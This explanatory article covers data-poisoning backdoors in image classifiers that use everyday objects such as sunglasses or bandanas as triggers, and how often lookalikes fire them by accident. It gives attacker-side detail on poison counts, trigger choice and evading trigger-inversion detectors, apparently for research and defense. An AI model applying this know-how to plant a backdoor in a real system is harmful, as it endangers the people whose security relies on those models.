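# Accidental activation of image backdoors triggered by everyday objects, colors and textures

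## What natural-feature backdoors are and how they fire by accident

A backdoor in an image model is a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into the model and that appears only when a specific feature, the trigger, is in the picture. On other images the model works as its owner expects. Much of the early research used digital marks as triggers, such as a bright pixel in one corner. Researchers have since shown that ordinary things such as sunglasses, a bandana, a traffic cone or a coffee mug also work. A natural-feature trigger is an ordinary object, color or texture that can appear in an unmanipulated image. The attacker does not need to alter the camera's output, because someone can wear the object or carry it into view. But other people also own sunglasses and mugs, and may set off the backdoor unknowingly. An accidental activation occurs when the backdoor fires on an image that nobody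 prepared for an attack, including when it fires for no visible reason.

### How mislabeled images plant a trigger

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is its answer. It computes these probabilities using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Developers run labeled pictures through the classifier, compute a loss (a measure of how far its predictions are from the given labels) and adjust the weights to reduce that loss. Then they check its accuracy on a validation set, which is a batch of labeled images kept out of training.

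This procedure doesn't check whether labels are true, so an attacker who can slip images into the training set can teach the model a false rule. This is called data poisoning. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe a simple case in which the attacker adds a few extra stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The many ordinary stop signs in the training set still teach the model that a red octagon means stop. The yellow square distinguishes the mislabeled signs from the rest, so the model can lower its loss by treating the square as evidence that overrides the octagon. "Speed limit sign" is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present.

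Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the poisoned training objective as a sum of two parts:

total loss = Σ loss(clean image, true label) + Σ loss(image with trigger, target label)

Training has to find one set of weights that makes both sums small. When it succeeds, the model classifies ordinary pictures correctly and reliably misclassifies triggered ones.

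The rule a model learns from edited pictures can also apply to real objects. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model on stop signs with a yellow square pasted in digitally. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On their test images, the same model misread 90.3% of the stop signs that had the square. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor, a difference few buyers would find suspicious.

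An attack can need very few poisoned images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked a face-recognition model trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Adding 57 pictures of faces with a digitally inserted pair of glasses made the attack succeed around 90% of the time. Wenger and colleagues had a far smaller training set, with ten volunteers, and needed to poison 15 to 25% of it. At that level, six of their seven worn objects worked well, all but a pair of earrings.

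Nearly every study of this kind reports two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of images containing the trigger on which the backdoor fires. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The names vary; for example, *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), which uses jeans as one of its triggers, calls the attack success rate "trigger accuracy". The baseline attack success rate also varies. In the ten-person study, a model with no backdoor still has an attack success rate of about 10%, presumably because a tenth of the test photographs show the target person, whom the model recognizes correctly.

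Attack success rate and clean accuracy don't measure accidental activation. The first is calculated only on images with the attacker's trigger, and the second depends on what the test set contains. A model could score perfectly on both and still misidentify everyone who wears a headband if the test set has no photos of people wearing one.

### From corner pixels to clothing

Gu and colleagues first tested their attack on a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They checked that this corner was dark in all the clean images and concluded there would be no false positives. That check is nearly enough for a pixel patch, because a camera will almost never produce a designed patch by chance. The backdoor therefore stays dormant until somebody edits an image.

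Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, formally distinguish triggers by whether they occur in normal inputs. No normal input contains a pixel-patch trigger, because somebody has to add the patch. Inputs with what they call a semantic trigger, such as a car in a rare color, are a subset of normal inputs. The paper groups physical objects with pixel patches because the attacker brings the object into the scene. That grouping suits an object that only the attacker owns, but not sunglasses, which many people will wear in front of a camera for their own reasons.

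An attacker has some control over whether a backdoor fires on scenes they haven't altered. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which studies models that many devices train jointly, points out that an attacker can pick a feature that occurs anyway, such as purple cars, or one that cannot occur without the attacker, such as a special hat. Some attackers would want the feature that occurs anyway, and the paper's example is someone who would like cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Once the backdoor is in the cars' software, every billboard with that advertisement sets it off, and the attacker never has to touch a billboard.

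Most attackers in the literature want to avoid accidental activation. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, an article from the research agency of the US intelligence services, gives the usual condition that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the errors will make users suspicious. The documentation of the agency's TrojAI program adds that the backdoor should not fire on test data either. IARPA also allows for a trigger that exists naturally but is present only when the attacker wants it, and gives the example of a model that classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian. This example doesn't quite fit the requirement that triggers be rare, because soldiers who have nothing to do with the attack also wear patches.

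Recent attacks increasingly use common objects as triggers. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on people in existing photographs, so the trigger looks like part of the scene. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as its trigger.

### Three accidents at one door

Chen and colleagues motivate their attack with an office building that has replaced its badges with face recognition. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the lock's training photographs so that it identifies anyone wearing one particular model of black sunglasses as the company's director, who may enter every room. The attacker plans to use this once, at night, but several hundred people walk up to the lock every day, and any of them wearing the same sunglasses could be identified as the director too.

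A bookkeeper has bought the same sunglasses, so the lock identifies the bookkeeper as the director and opens. This is an exact-trigger accident, in which an innocent person wears the item that the attacker chose.

A courier arrives in a different pair of glasses, with rounder lenses and a brown frame, and the lock again misidentifies the wearer as the director. This is a lookalike accident, in which something that resembles the trigger, but isn't what the attacker chose, activates the backdoor. Ski goggles or heavy reading glasses could also cause one.

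The lock then makes the same mistake with an intern who has nothing on their face. We can call this a trigger-free accident because nothing in view resembles the trigger.

The building's security staff would see three identical-looking wrong entries under the director's name. But the entries have different causes, and the attacker can do different things about each one.

In the bookkeeper's case the backdoor works as designed. The attacker's rule was to identify anyone in these sunglasses as the director, and the bookkeeper met that condition. Better training does not help, because whatever makes the backdoor reliable for the attacker makes it about as reliable for the bookkeeper. Suppose the attacker adds counterexamples, which are correctly labeled training photographs that teach the model when not to fire, in this case photographs of innocent people in the same sunglasses. The sunglasses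 then appear with the director's label in some pictures and with the wearer's own name in others. Either the model learns to give the sunglasses less weight, and the attack success rate falls, or it finds another feature that separates the two groups, and that feature becomes part of the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make the general point that, with semantic triggers, the model's ordinary task and the backdoor task require different outputs for every image in X*, so a model can do well at both only if X* is a small share of the images it receives.

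The best way for an attacker to prevent accidental activation is to choose a different trigger. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme version in which the trigger is a single photograph of one person's face. Five poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate in all ten repetitions. Almost nobody else can activate such a backdoor by accident, but accomplices can't use it either, whereas they could share a pair of sunglasses used as a trigger.

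The courier's case is a fault in the attack. If the training photographs showed either the attacker's sunglasses or bare eyes, then a broad rule, "something dark across the eyes", fits the labels as well as the narrow rule, "this particular pair". Counterexamples can help here, because training penalizes the broad rule when it misclassifies correctly labeled photographs of other eyewear. Experiments are needed to determine how large the problem is and how much counterexamples help. Chen and colleagues reported that none of the other glasses they tested set off the backdoor in their models, but Wenger and colleagues photographed people in a range of everyday accessories and found many that did.

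In the earlier test, Chen and colleagues let their system accept an identity only if its probability exceeded 0.85, and otherwise return "not sure". They dropped this requirement when they counted lookalikes, which makes their count of zero more impressive. But a laboratory count made this way could overstate the danger at a real door. A lookalike may make the director's label the most probable one without raising its probability above the threshold, and the door would then stay shut.

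A case like the intern's usually means that the model has tied the target label to something other than the trigger. The failed earrings illustrate this. Face-recognition models base their decisions mostly on the middle of the face, and earrings hang outside it. Wenger and colleagues found that models with an earring backdoor did worse on ordinary photographs and that their mistakes tended toward the target label. For one of the three network designs, clean accuracy fell to 63%, from 100% without a backdoor. The researchers believe that these models had learned to associate the target label with facial features that happened to be common in the poisoned photographs, so people with those features set off the backdoor without wearing earrings. Frequent accidents of this kind lower clean accuracy, so the owner's ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching them. Accidents caused by lookalikes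 can escape the same tests entirely, as with the headbands above.

The line between the last two kinds is blurry. If a dark fringe of hair or a shadow across the eyes activates the backdoor, one person will call it a lookalike and another will say that nothing in the image resembled sunglasses. In practice, the classification depends on the choice of test images.

### What the published rates count

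The general term for these measurements is false-trigger rate, the share of a stated set of innocent images on which the backdoor fires. The rate has to be reported with the set, because a backdoor that fires on 2% of people in sunglasses is very different from one that fires on 2% of all passers-by.

Published studies give similar names to rates measured on quite different sets of inputs. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, planted backdoors in models that give driving advice, using triggers such as a red balloon, and then tested the models on ordinary street photographs. Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, did something comparable with simulated household robots, using a kitchen knife or a vase as the trigger. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, and the images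 without the trigger are video frames in which the objects are not in that relation.

| Study | Name of the measure | Innocent images in the test | Accident counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | "false positives" | Clean digits that already contain the bright corner | Exact-trigger |
| Chen and colleagues | Attack success rate with a wrong key | Faces with a different pair of glasses or another wrong pattern | Lookalike |
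| Wenger and colleagues | False positive rate | People wearing other accessories | Lookalike |
| *CIS-BA* | False trigger rate | Frames that fail the condition on the objects' positions | Lookalike |
| Ni and colleagues | False attack rate | Unmodified street photographs | Mostly trigger-free |
| Zhan and colleagues | False triggering rate | Scenes without the trigger object | Trigger-free |

"False trigger rate" and "false triggering rate" measure different kinds of accidental activation, so the two figures are not directly comparable. One covers inputs that resemble the trigger, and the other covers inputs that contain nothing like it.

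The driving study's rates mostly count trigger-free accidents, but perhaps not entirely, because its definition requires only that the test images be benign. One of its five triggers is a traffic cone, which is common on streets. If some test photographs contained real cones, the rate for that trigger combines exact-trigger accidents with trigger-free ones. Red balloons are much less likely to cause this problem.

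"False positive" needs more care than the other names because, in work on defenses, it already means a detector's mistaken flagging of an innocent image or model as malicious. Wenger and colleagues use the phrase both ways in the same paper. In their appendix, the false positive rate is how often an innocent accessory sets off the backdoor. In the main text, they report a false positive rate of 58 to 74% for Activation Clustering, a defense that looks for poisoned training pictures by comparing the activity they cause inside the network. That figure concerns clean pictures that the defense wrongly marked as poisoned, not accidental activations of the backdoor. A high rate of accidental activations hurts the attacker, while a high rate of false alarms from a detector helps.

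### Why attackers want both specificity and robustness

Specificity is the degree to which a backdoor responds only to its chosen trigger. The attacker at the office door wants it because any stray entry under the director's name could lead someone to ask questions, and because every stranger the lock admits has used an opening the attacker meant to keep private.

Robustness is how well the backdoor still fires when the trigger's angle, lighting, size or position changes. This matters little for a pixel patch, because the attacker can paste the same pixels into the same corner each time, but a worn object looks different in every photograph. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Chen and colleagues saw this when five friends posed in real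 glasses from five angles each. With sunglasses, the attack worked in every photograph of two of the friends after 40 poisoned images, but it still failed on some photographs of the others after 200. The attack was harder to carry out with reading glasses. *DETOUR* addresses the problem by training on the mug from several views, at many sizes and places in the frame, so that the trigger works across a range of cameras and distances.

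According to Zhan and colleagues, the model therefore has to recognize an object whose appearance varies a great deal, yet behave normally whenever that object is absent. These requirements tend to conflict, because training on blurred, tilted and half-hidden sunglasses teaches the model to accept weaker evidence, which a blurred view of the wrong pair also supplies. They don't always conflict, though. A person can recognize a friend's glasses from the side without confusing them with everyone else's, and in the robot experiments, training on matched scenes with and without the trigger object raised the attack success rate while reducing stray activations.

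Writing from the attacker's perspective, Wenger and colleagues advise choosing a trigger that is unusual enough to avoid false positives but common enough not to draw attention. These requirements conflict. A feathered carnival mask would rarely set off the backdoor by accident, but it would draw attention at an office entrance. Black sunglasses would go unnoticed, but they are too common to avoid false positives.

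How robust a backdoor needs to be depends on the attacker's situation. Chen and colleagues regard even a 20% success rate with the reading glasses as a serious threat because, with five angles per person, at least one angle works. An attacker alone at a lock at night needs the backdoor to fire only once, and can turn their head and try again. Repeated chances also make accidental activation more likely. Staff and visitors walk past the camera thousands of times, so even a small chance per person can add up to many wrong entries before the attacker arrives.

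## Theory: what sets the number of accidental activations

The rate of wrong entries at the office door follows by simple arithmetic from how often the camera sees each kind of image and how often the backdoor fires on that kind. The arithmetic starts from the conflict between a backdoored model's two tasks, which also helps to explain why a common object makes a poor trigger.

### What a common trigger costs in clean accuracy

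Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a conflict over X*, their name for the inputs that contain the trigger. If some of the owner's photographs show people in sunglasses, the owner and the attacker want different answers for them. Each photograph that gets the attacker's answer lowers the model's clean accuracy, so the model can appear normal only if there are few such photographs.

The size of the loss follows directly. Let p be the trigger's prevalence, the share of ordinary images that contain it, and let a be the attack success rate. The backdoor then fires on a share p × a of ordinary images, usually replacing a correct answer with a wrong one:

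loss of clean accuracy ≈ p × a

If the backdoor fires on 95% of visitors who wear the attacker's sunglasses, the lock's accuracy falls by about 0.095 percentage points when one visitor in 1,000 wears them, and by 9.5 points when one in ten does.

This overstates the loss somewhat, because the backdoor does no damage when the target label is correct or when the model would have been wrong anyway. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor in a model that classifies film reviews, meant to make it label any review naming the director Ed Wood as positive. The backdoor raised the share of reviews labeled positive after the name was inserted from 53% to 98%, so it changed the answer for a little under half of them. Accuracy on 5,000 ordinary test reviews fell from 91.4% to 91.3%, a difference of about five reviews. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the small change to how few of the test reviews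 mention Ed Wood.

The estimate can also be too low, because p × a covers only people like the bookkeeper, who wear the exact trigger. The same researchers used a small Android toy as the trigger for a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Very few of the test photographs can have shown that toy, so p × a predicts almost no loss, yet accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. When the trigger was a pixel pattern, accuracy stayed at 69.1%. During training, green and yellow rectangles stood in for the toy, so other green and yellow things may have set off the backdoor. The extra round of training could also have changed accuracy by itself.

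### Counting all three kinds of accident

Adding the lookalike and trigger-free accidents gives the expected number of accidental activations, A, among N images:

A = N(p1·a1 + p2·a2 + p3·a3)

Here p1 is the share of images with the trigger, p2 the share with a lookalike but no trigger, and p3 the share with neither, so the three add up to 1. Each a is the rate at which the backdoor fires on the corresponding group. The first is close to the attack success rate, and the other two are false-trigger rates.

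The numbers below are illustrative and come from no study. They describe a group of cameras that takes 100,000 images a day.

| Image contains | Share | Images a day | Activation rate | Activations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 0.1% | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| A lookalike | 2% | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Neither | 97.9% | 97,900 | 0.1% | 98 |
| Total | 100% | 100,000 | | about 593 |

Lookalikes cause two thirds of the accidents, even though the backdoor fires on only one in five of them. The cameras capture twenty lookalikes for every real trigger, so lookalikes cause more accidents than the trigger once the backdoor fires on more than about 5% of them. Halving the response to lookalikes would prevent 200 accidents a day, compared with about 48 from halving the trigger's prevalence. In practice, a rarer object probably has rarer lookalikes too, so choosing a rarer trigger would also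 reduce the accidents lookalikes cause.

Here, an activation rate of 0.1% on trigger-free images produces as many accidental activations as the trigger itself. A laboratory test can easily miss a rate this low, since a test on 1,000 trigger-free images has a 37% chance of recording no activations. Rejecting a rate of 0.1% at the usual 5% significance level takes about 3,000 trigger-free images with no activations.

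With these numbers, the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by up to 0.59 points, about six times the loss of p × a from the trigger alone. However, the measured loss would be only about 0.1 points on a test set without any eyewear.

Moving the blurry border between "lookalike" and "neither" does not change the total, because a broader definition of a lookalike raises p2 but probably lowers a2. This holds only if the shares and the rates refer to the same groups of images. If a laboratory measures a2 on the closest lookalikes it can find, and someone multiplies it by the share of visitors in any eyewear, the result will be too high. Realistic values of p have to come from counts of such objects in real image collections.

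A is also an average, and accidental activations cluster. Someone who wears the same sunglasses every morning can set off the backdoor every morning, so the 95 exact-trigger activations might come from a few people.

### Why common features are hard to plant

Prevalence also affects whether the attacker can plant the trigger in the first place. Suppose that m poisoned training images share a feature and carry the target label, while c correctly labeled images have the same feature and carry other labels. A model that sees only this feature has to assign the target label a single probability, q, for all of them. The usual training loss charges −log q for each poisoned image and −log(1 − q) for each correct one. The total is smallest at

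q = m / (m + c)

With 100 poisoned images and 20 correctly labeled ones, q is 0.83 and the backdoor will usually work. If there are 400 correctly labeled images instead, q falls to 0.2 and the model will mostly predict the true labels. A lock that opens only for probabilities above 0.85, like the one Chen and colleagues tested, would stay closed even in the first case.

In a large training set, c is roughly the feature's prevalence times the number of images. Among 100,000 photographs, a feature with a prevalence of 0.1% appears in 100 correctly labeled images, and one with a prevalence of 2% appears in 2,000. To reach 0.83, the attacker needs five times as many poisoned images as correctly labeled ones, or 500 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. A backdoor that uses a common feature therefore takes more poisoned images to plant and is then activated by accident more often.

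Whether a feature is common depends on where the model is used. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov remark that white pixels make ineffective triggers in Arctic photographs, so an attacker has to know the general kind of image but not the individual pictures. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) uses the same idea to attack jointly trained models. Its attackers use "edge-case examples", which are inputs whose probability under the ordinary data falls below some small threshold. Few honest participants will hold images that contradict these examples.

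Among other simplifications, the formula treats all the other labels as one. If the 400 correct images are spread evenly over ten people, each person gets a probability of 0.08, and the target label wins with 0.2. The formula also ignores the rest of the picture, which a real model also processes, so a second feature that the poisoned photographs share, such as the background, may become part of the trigger.

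When no correctly labeled image has the feature, c is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1 whether the attacker supplies one image or a thousand, but in real training the number matters. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added patterns to a few training images of one class and left the labels correct. They counted the test images for which adding the pattern noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class. With a strong pattern of random noise across the whole picture, one to three examples among 50,000 or more were enough for a clear effect. Small patterns in one place generally had weaker effects for the same number of examples. A color cast or dim lighting also covers the whole picture, so it may be easier to plant than a small object such as an earring, although random noise only roughly resembles either.

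Yang and colleagues also describe a similar error in a model that nobody had attacked. A face-recognition training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting model gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for all pictures with pink backgrounds. Since clean models can make such errors, a fair estimate of A should subtract the wrong answers that the same model would give without the backdoor.

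### Where ordinary images are sparse

The argument also works without a feature that is clearly present or absent. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) treats each image as a point in space and the trigger as a fixed shift. Poisoning an image moves it by that shift and relabels it. Given enough data, a model learns the average label at each point. That average again has the form m/(m + c), where m and c are now the densities of poisoned and correctly labeled images around the point.

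They then prove limits on what the attacker can achieve. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the training data, and let g be the lowest density of clean images from the non-target class in the area where the trigger puts its images. With enough training data, and for constants C > 0 and k ≥ 1,

error on clean images ≥ C(ρg)^k

error on triggered images ≥ C((1 − ρ)g)^k

As long as g is above zero, both errors persist however much data the model is trained on. Adding poison lowers the limit on the attacker's errors and raises the limit on the owner's. This version of the conflict argument does not depend on the training method. The only way to lower both limits at once is to make g smaller by choosing a trigger that moves images to where clean ones are scarce.

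For data that follow a bell curve, the best trigger of a given size points in the direction in which clean images vary least. If clean images don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size works in that direction. Gu and colleagues, for example, put a bright pixel in a corner that was dark in every clean digit. Wang and colleagues checked the general result on two clouds of points in a plane, with 100 training points and 20% of them poisoned. The attack made the fewest errors when the trigger pushed points at right angles to the line between the clouds, which was also the direction where the clouds were narrowest.

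Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about direction for linear models in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. Their proof covers the case where the number of measurements per image is comparable to the number of images. They saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network, when they trained it to tell airplanes from cars with 5% of the data poisoned.

A feature that is either present or absent has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is its prevalence. This is about 0.001 at a prevalence of 0.1% and 0.25 at 50%, so a direction with little variance is roughly a feature that ordinary images seldom have. This describes worn objects only loosely, because a pair of sunglasses changes different pixels in every photograph instead of adding a fixed shift to the image. Wang and colleagues also allow the points to be a network's internal summaries of the images, where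 sunglasses might behave more like a fixed shift.

A less expected result concerns the strength of the trigger during training. Flynn and colleagues kept the trigger's strength fixed at test time and varied it in the poisoned images. In the linear case, the model's sensitivity to a trigger of training strength α has the form

sensitivity ≈ Kα / (B + Cα²)

where K, B and C are positive and don't depend on α. Sensitivity rises at first, peaks and then falls. When the training trigger is very strong, a small weight on it is enough to fit the poisoned images, and a trigger of ordinary strength then has little effect. Clean accuracy, meanwhile, goes up with α. If this carries over to objects, an attacker who trains on oversized, sharply lit sunglasses would get a backdoor that responds less to faint evidence. That would spare some people in lookalikes, but it would also make the backdoor less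 reliable for the attacker in a dim lobby.

### The TrojAI analysis of task distance

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), links a trigger's tolerance to how easily a defender can detect the backdoor. It compares two distributions of image-label pairs. One is the ordinary task, in which images appear as often as they normally occur and have their normal labels. The other is the task the attacker trains the model to do. The report bounds the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of pairs. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

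The bound has four terms:

| Term | Meaning | At the office door |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(B) | Share of ordinary images on which adding the trigger would produce the target label | Visitors whom the sunglasses would turn into the director |
| κ | How many times more common those images are in ordinary use than their counterparts with the trigger | 900, if 90% of visitors are in that group and 0.1% wear the sunglasses |
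| β | How heavily the attacker's task features triggered images, relative to Pr(B) | Rises with the share of poisoned photographs |
| Δ | How much the outputs on triggered images differ between the two tasks, from 0 to 1 | Near 1 if the sunglasses almost always work |

When κβ ≥ 1, the distance d satisfies

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B)

where Z rescales the attacker's distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1. This is easier to read after two substitutions. The right-hand side is just the share of triggered images in the attacker's task, which we can write as s. Pr(B)/κ is their share in ordinary use, t. The bound becomes

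s − (1 − Δ)t ≤ d ≤ s

and the condition κβ ≥ 1 becomes s ≥ t, meaning that triggered images are at least as common in the attacker's task as in ordinary life.

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and fuller version of the analysis, shows that the attacker gets the smallest distance by setting s equal to t. The lower bound is then Δt, the trigger's prevalence times the change in output, which is again p × a. With the figures from the table of activations, it is 0.1% × 0.95, or 0.095%, the same 95 images in 100,000.

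So far the analysis assumes that the backdoored model differs from a clean one only on images with the trigger. Reese and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways. First, they define robust inputs, which are images that set off the backdoor even when the trigger is slightly altered. A trigger that still works after more alteration has more robust inputs, which increases Pr(B). Second, they define side-effect inputs, which are trigger-free images on which the backdoored model and a clean model disagree, such as the intern with nothing on their face. More side-effect inputs increase β. Both changes raise the upper bound on the distance. An attacker who trains for robustness, so that the sunglasses work from every angle, would then have a backdoored model that is easier to tell from a clean one.

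That account is plausible, but distance predicts the number of accidents poorly. If triggered images make up 10% of the attacker's task and 0.1% of ordinary images, and Δ is 0.95, the distance is almost exactly 10%, about a hundred times the minimum. Nearly all of that distance reflects how much poison the attacker used. A pixel patch that never occurs in ordinary images would also have a distance of 10%, but nobody would activate the backdoor by accident with the exact trigger.

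The condition s ≥ t is also a less safe assumption for everyday objects than for patches. Reese and colleagues consider it generally true, and it is true for rare triggers. If the trigger is common, the attacker may not have enough poison to meet the condition, though an attack can work without meeting it. In one experiment by Tang and colleagues, β was about a ninth of the value the condition requires, and the attack still succeeded on 79% of triggered images. The ideal attacker's task also gives every triggered image the label the attacker wants. But if the trigger is a common object, the training set still contains correctly labeled photographs of it, and by the m/(m + c) argument the model may not learn the attacker's label at all.

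Tang and colleagues tested whether distance predicts detection using six attacks on four image collections, with 200 backdoored models for each combination and 200 clean models per collection. They ran six detectors and measured detectability by the accuracy of the best one. The correlation between distance and detectability was 0.98, but four of the six attacks have distances close to the maximum, so this figure depends largely on three clusters of points. A second test, which varied the distance of a single attack in nine steps, gave about the same correlation and is more convincing. Both tests used only digital triggers.

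A more serious problem for the claim about tolerant triggers is that the distances in these comparisons are divided by both Pr(B) and β, the two terms through which robust inputs and side-effect inputs are supposed to matter. β was also the same throughout. The experiments therefore support the role of κ and Δ, but the link between tolerant triggers and detection remains a prediction.

The values of κ are doubtful as well. Tang and colleagues estimated them using an image-generating network and got about 395 for a small digital patch. If that were accurate, ordinary data would contain one patched image for every 395 unpatched ones of the same kind, which is far too many for a patch that somebody has to add. The estimate probably reflects how smoothly the generator treats similar images more than how often a camera would capture the trigger.

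Even with a correct distance, we could not tell whether a defender would find the backdoor. For detectors that compare models' outputs, Tang and colleagues prove that a small distance leaves little difference to find, but they do not prove that a large distance makes the difference easy to find. Trigger inversion, arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, works backward from a model to a pattern that forces the target label. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when the trigger is hard to tell from ordinary image content, as a pair of sunglasses is.

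## Photographs of people wearing lookalike accessories

The worked example of the camera network assumed that the backdoor fires on 20% of lookalikes, and lookalikes then caused most of the accidents. Wenger and colleagues measured that rate for two worn triggers, a bandana and a pair of sunglasses, in the supplement to their paper on physical backdoors. For other pairs of sunglasses, the rate was almost zero in one set of models and 100% in another. The two sets had the same trigger and differed mainly in whether anyone in the clean training photographs wore eyeglasses.

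### Ten volunteers and 26 accessories

For the main experiments, Wenger and colleagues used a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs and one of seven triggers in the other 2,670. The triggers were colored dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary face tattoo, a piece of white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings.

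A few hundred photographs are too few to train a face-recognition model from scratch, so the researchers started with three networks already trained to tell faces apart on large public collections. They replaced the final layer with one that classifies each image as one of the ten volunteers, and trained only the last two layers on their own photographs. They repeated each attack with every volunteer as the target label and averaged the results.

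By the usual measures, the bandana and the sunglasses are about equally good triggers. With a quarter of the training photographs poisoned, the attack success rate was 98 to 99% for the bandana, depending on the network, and 94 to 100% for the sunglasses. Clean accuracy never fell below 94% with either. An attacker who saw only these scores would have no reason to expect more accidental activations from one than from the other.

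To measure false positive rates, the researchers photographed the volunteers again in 26 common accessories, including headbands, hats, eyeglasses, masks, scarves and jewelry. Some of these only loosely count as lookalikes, since a necklace, for example, doesn't look much like a bandana. The supplement doesn't give the number of photographs per accessory, so the individual rates have no margins of error.

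### Headbands and hats set off the bandana backdoor

More than half of the 26 accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Wenger and colleagues single out hats and headbands for their very high rates. The headbands came in several colors, so the models probably responded to something broader than the color of the attacker's bandana.

The supplement shows the individual rates in a bar chart without printing their values. If at least 14 of the 26 accessories had rates above 50%, the average was at least about 27%, even if the other 12 never set off the backdoor.

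A mask or a hat can also cause a model with no backdoor to misidentify the wearer, and the supplement gives no rates for clean models on these photographs. But such errors can explain only a small part of the result. When a clean model misidentifies one of ten people, it could output any of nine wrong names. Averaged over all ten possible target labels, only one error in nine produces the target label. Even a model that misidentified every wearer would have a false positive rate of about 11%.

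At the office door, a rate of 50% would soon be a nuisance to the attacker. If 300 people arrive in a day and ten of them wear hats or headbands, the lock identifies about five of those ten as the director, unless it also requires a high probability before it opens. The owner's tests could fail to reveal this at all. For two of the three networks, the bandana models had a clean accuracy of 100%, because the clean test photographs came from the same set of 535 as the training photographs and rarely, if ever, showed anything that triggered the backdoor.

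The bandana was also an unusually robust trigger. When the researchers filmed volunteers wearing it in a new setting, the backdoor fired on 95% of the still frames. In an earlier version of the paper, Wenger and colleagues blurred and compressed their test photographs, and the bandana's attack success rate stayed high throughout. A backdoor that fires on a badly blurred bandana may rely on little more than a band of cloth, which a headband also has. This fits the expected conflict between robustness and specificity, although comparing two triggers can't establish it.

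### Eyeglasses as unplanned counterexamples

The 26 accessories set off the sunglasses backdoor only 20% of the time on average, and up to half of those cases could be ordinary misclassifications. Wenger and colleagues then tried 15 other pairs of sunglasses, which should be the closest lookalikes, and 14 of them never set off the backdoor.

Oddly, masks, scarves and hats set off a sunglasses backdoor more often than other sunglasses did. The researchers looked for a reason and found that three of their ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in the clean training photographs. They removed these three, trained new models on the remaining seven and repeated the test.

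| Accessories tested on the sunglasses backdoor | Ten people, three in eyeglasses | Seven people, none in eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 other pairs of sunglasses | Zero for 14 pairs, above zero for one | 100% for every pair |
| 26 other accessories | 20% on average | Above 50% on average |

In the seven-person training set, every photograph with something over the eyes had the target label, and every photograph with bare eyes had the name of the person shown. A model could fit all of these labels by treating any eyewear as a sign of the target person, and the models did so for every pair of sunglasses tested.

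Training penalized the broad rule that anyone with eyewear gets the target label, because it would have misidentified the three eyeglass wearers, though nobody had planned their photographs as counterexamples. The formula m/(m + c), where m is the number of poisoned photographs and c the number of clean ones with eyewear, gives a rough estimate of their effect. Four fifths of the 535 clean photographs went into training, or about 43 per person. If the three wore their glasses in all of theirs, that makes about 128 correctly labeled photographs with eyewear. Poisoning a quarter of the training set takes about 143 photographs. A model that noticed only the presence of eyewear would then give the target label a probability of 0.53, compared with 1 if there were no eyeglass wearers.

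A probability of 0.53 would still be higher than the probabilities for the three wearers' names, which are about 0.16 each. But the models also process the rest of the face, which can decide the answer if eyewear is only moderate evidence for the target label, though not if it is certain evidence. The attacker's own pair still works because its particular frame and lenses appear almost exclusively with the target label.

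This explanation is incomplete. Assuming the eyeglasses had clear lenses, the rule "dark lenses mean the target person" would also have fitted every training photograph, and it would have misidentified people wearing most of the 15 other pairs as the target. The models learned a narrower rule than the labels required, and the supplement does not show what it was. Perhaps unfamiliar sunglasses look enough like eyeglasses that the models treated them as partial evidence for the three people who wore eyeglasses. The models may then have misidentified some wearers of the 15 pairs as one of those three people, but the false positive rate would not include these errors because it counts only misidentifications as the target.

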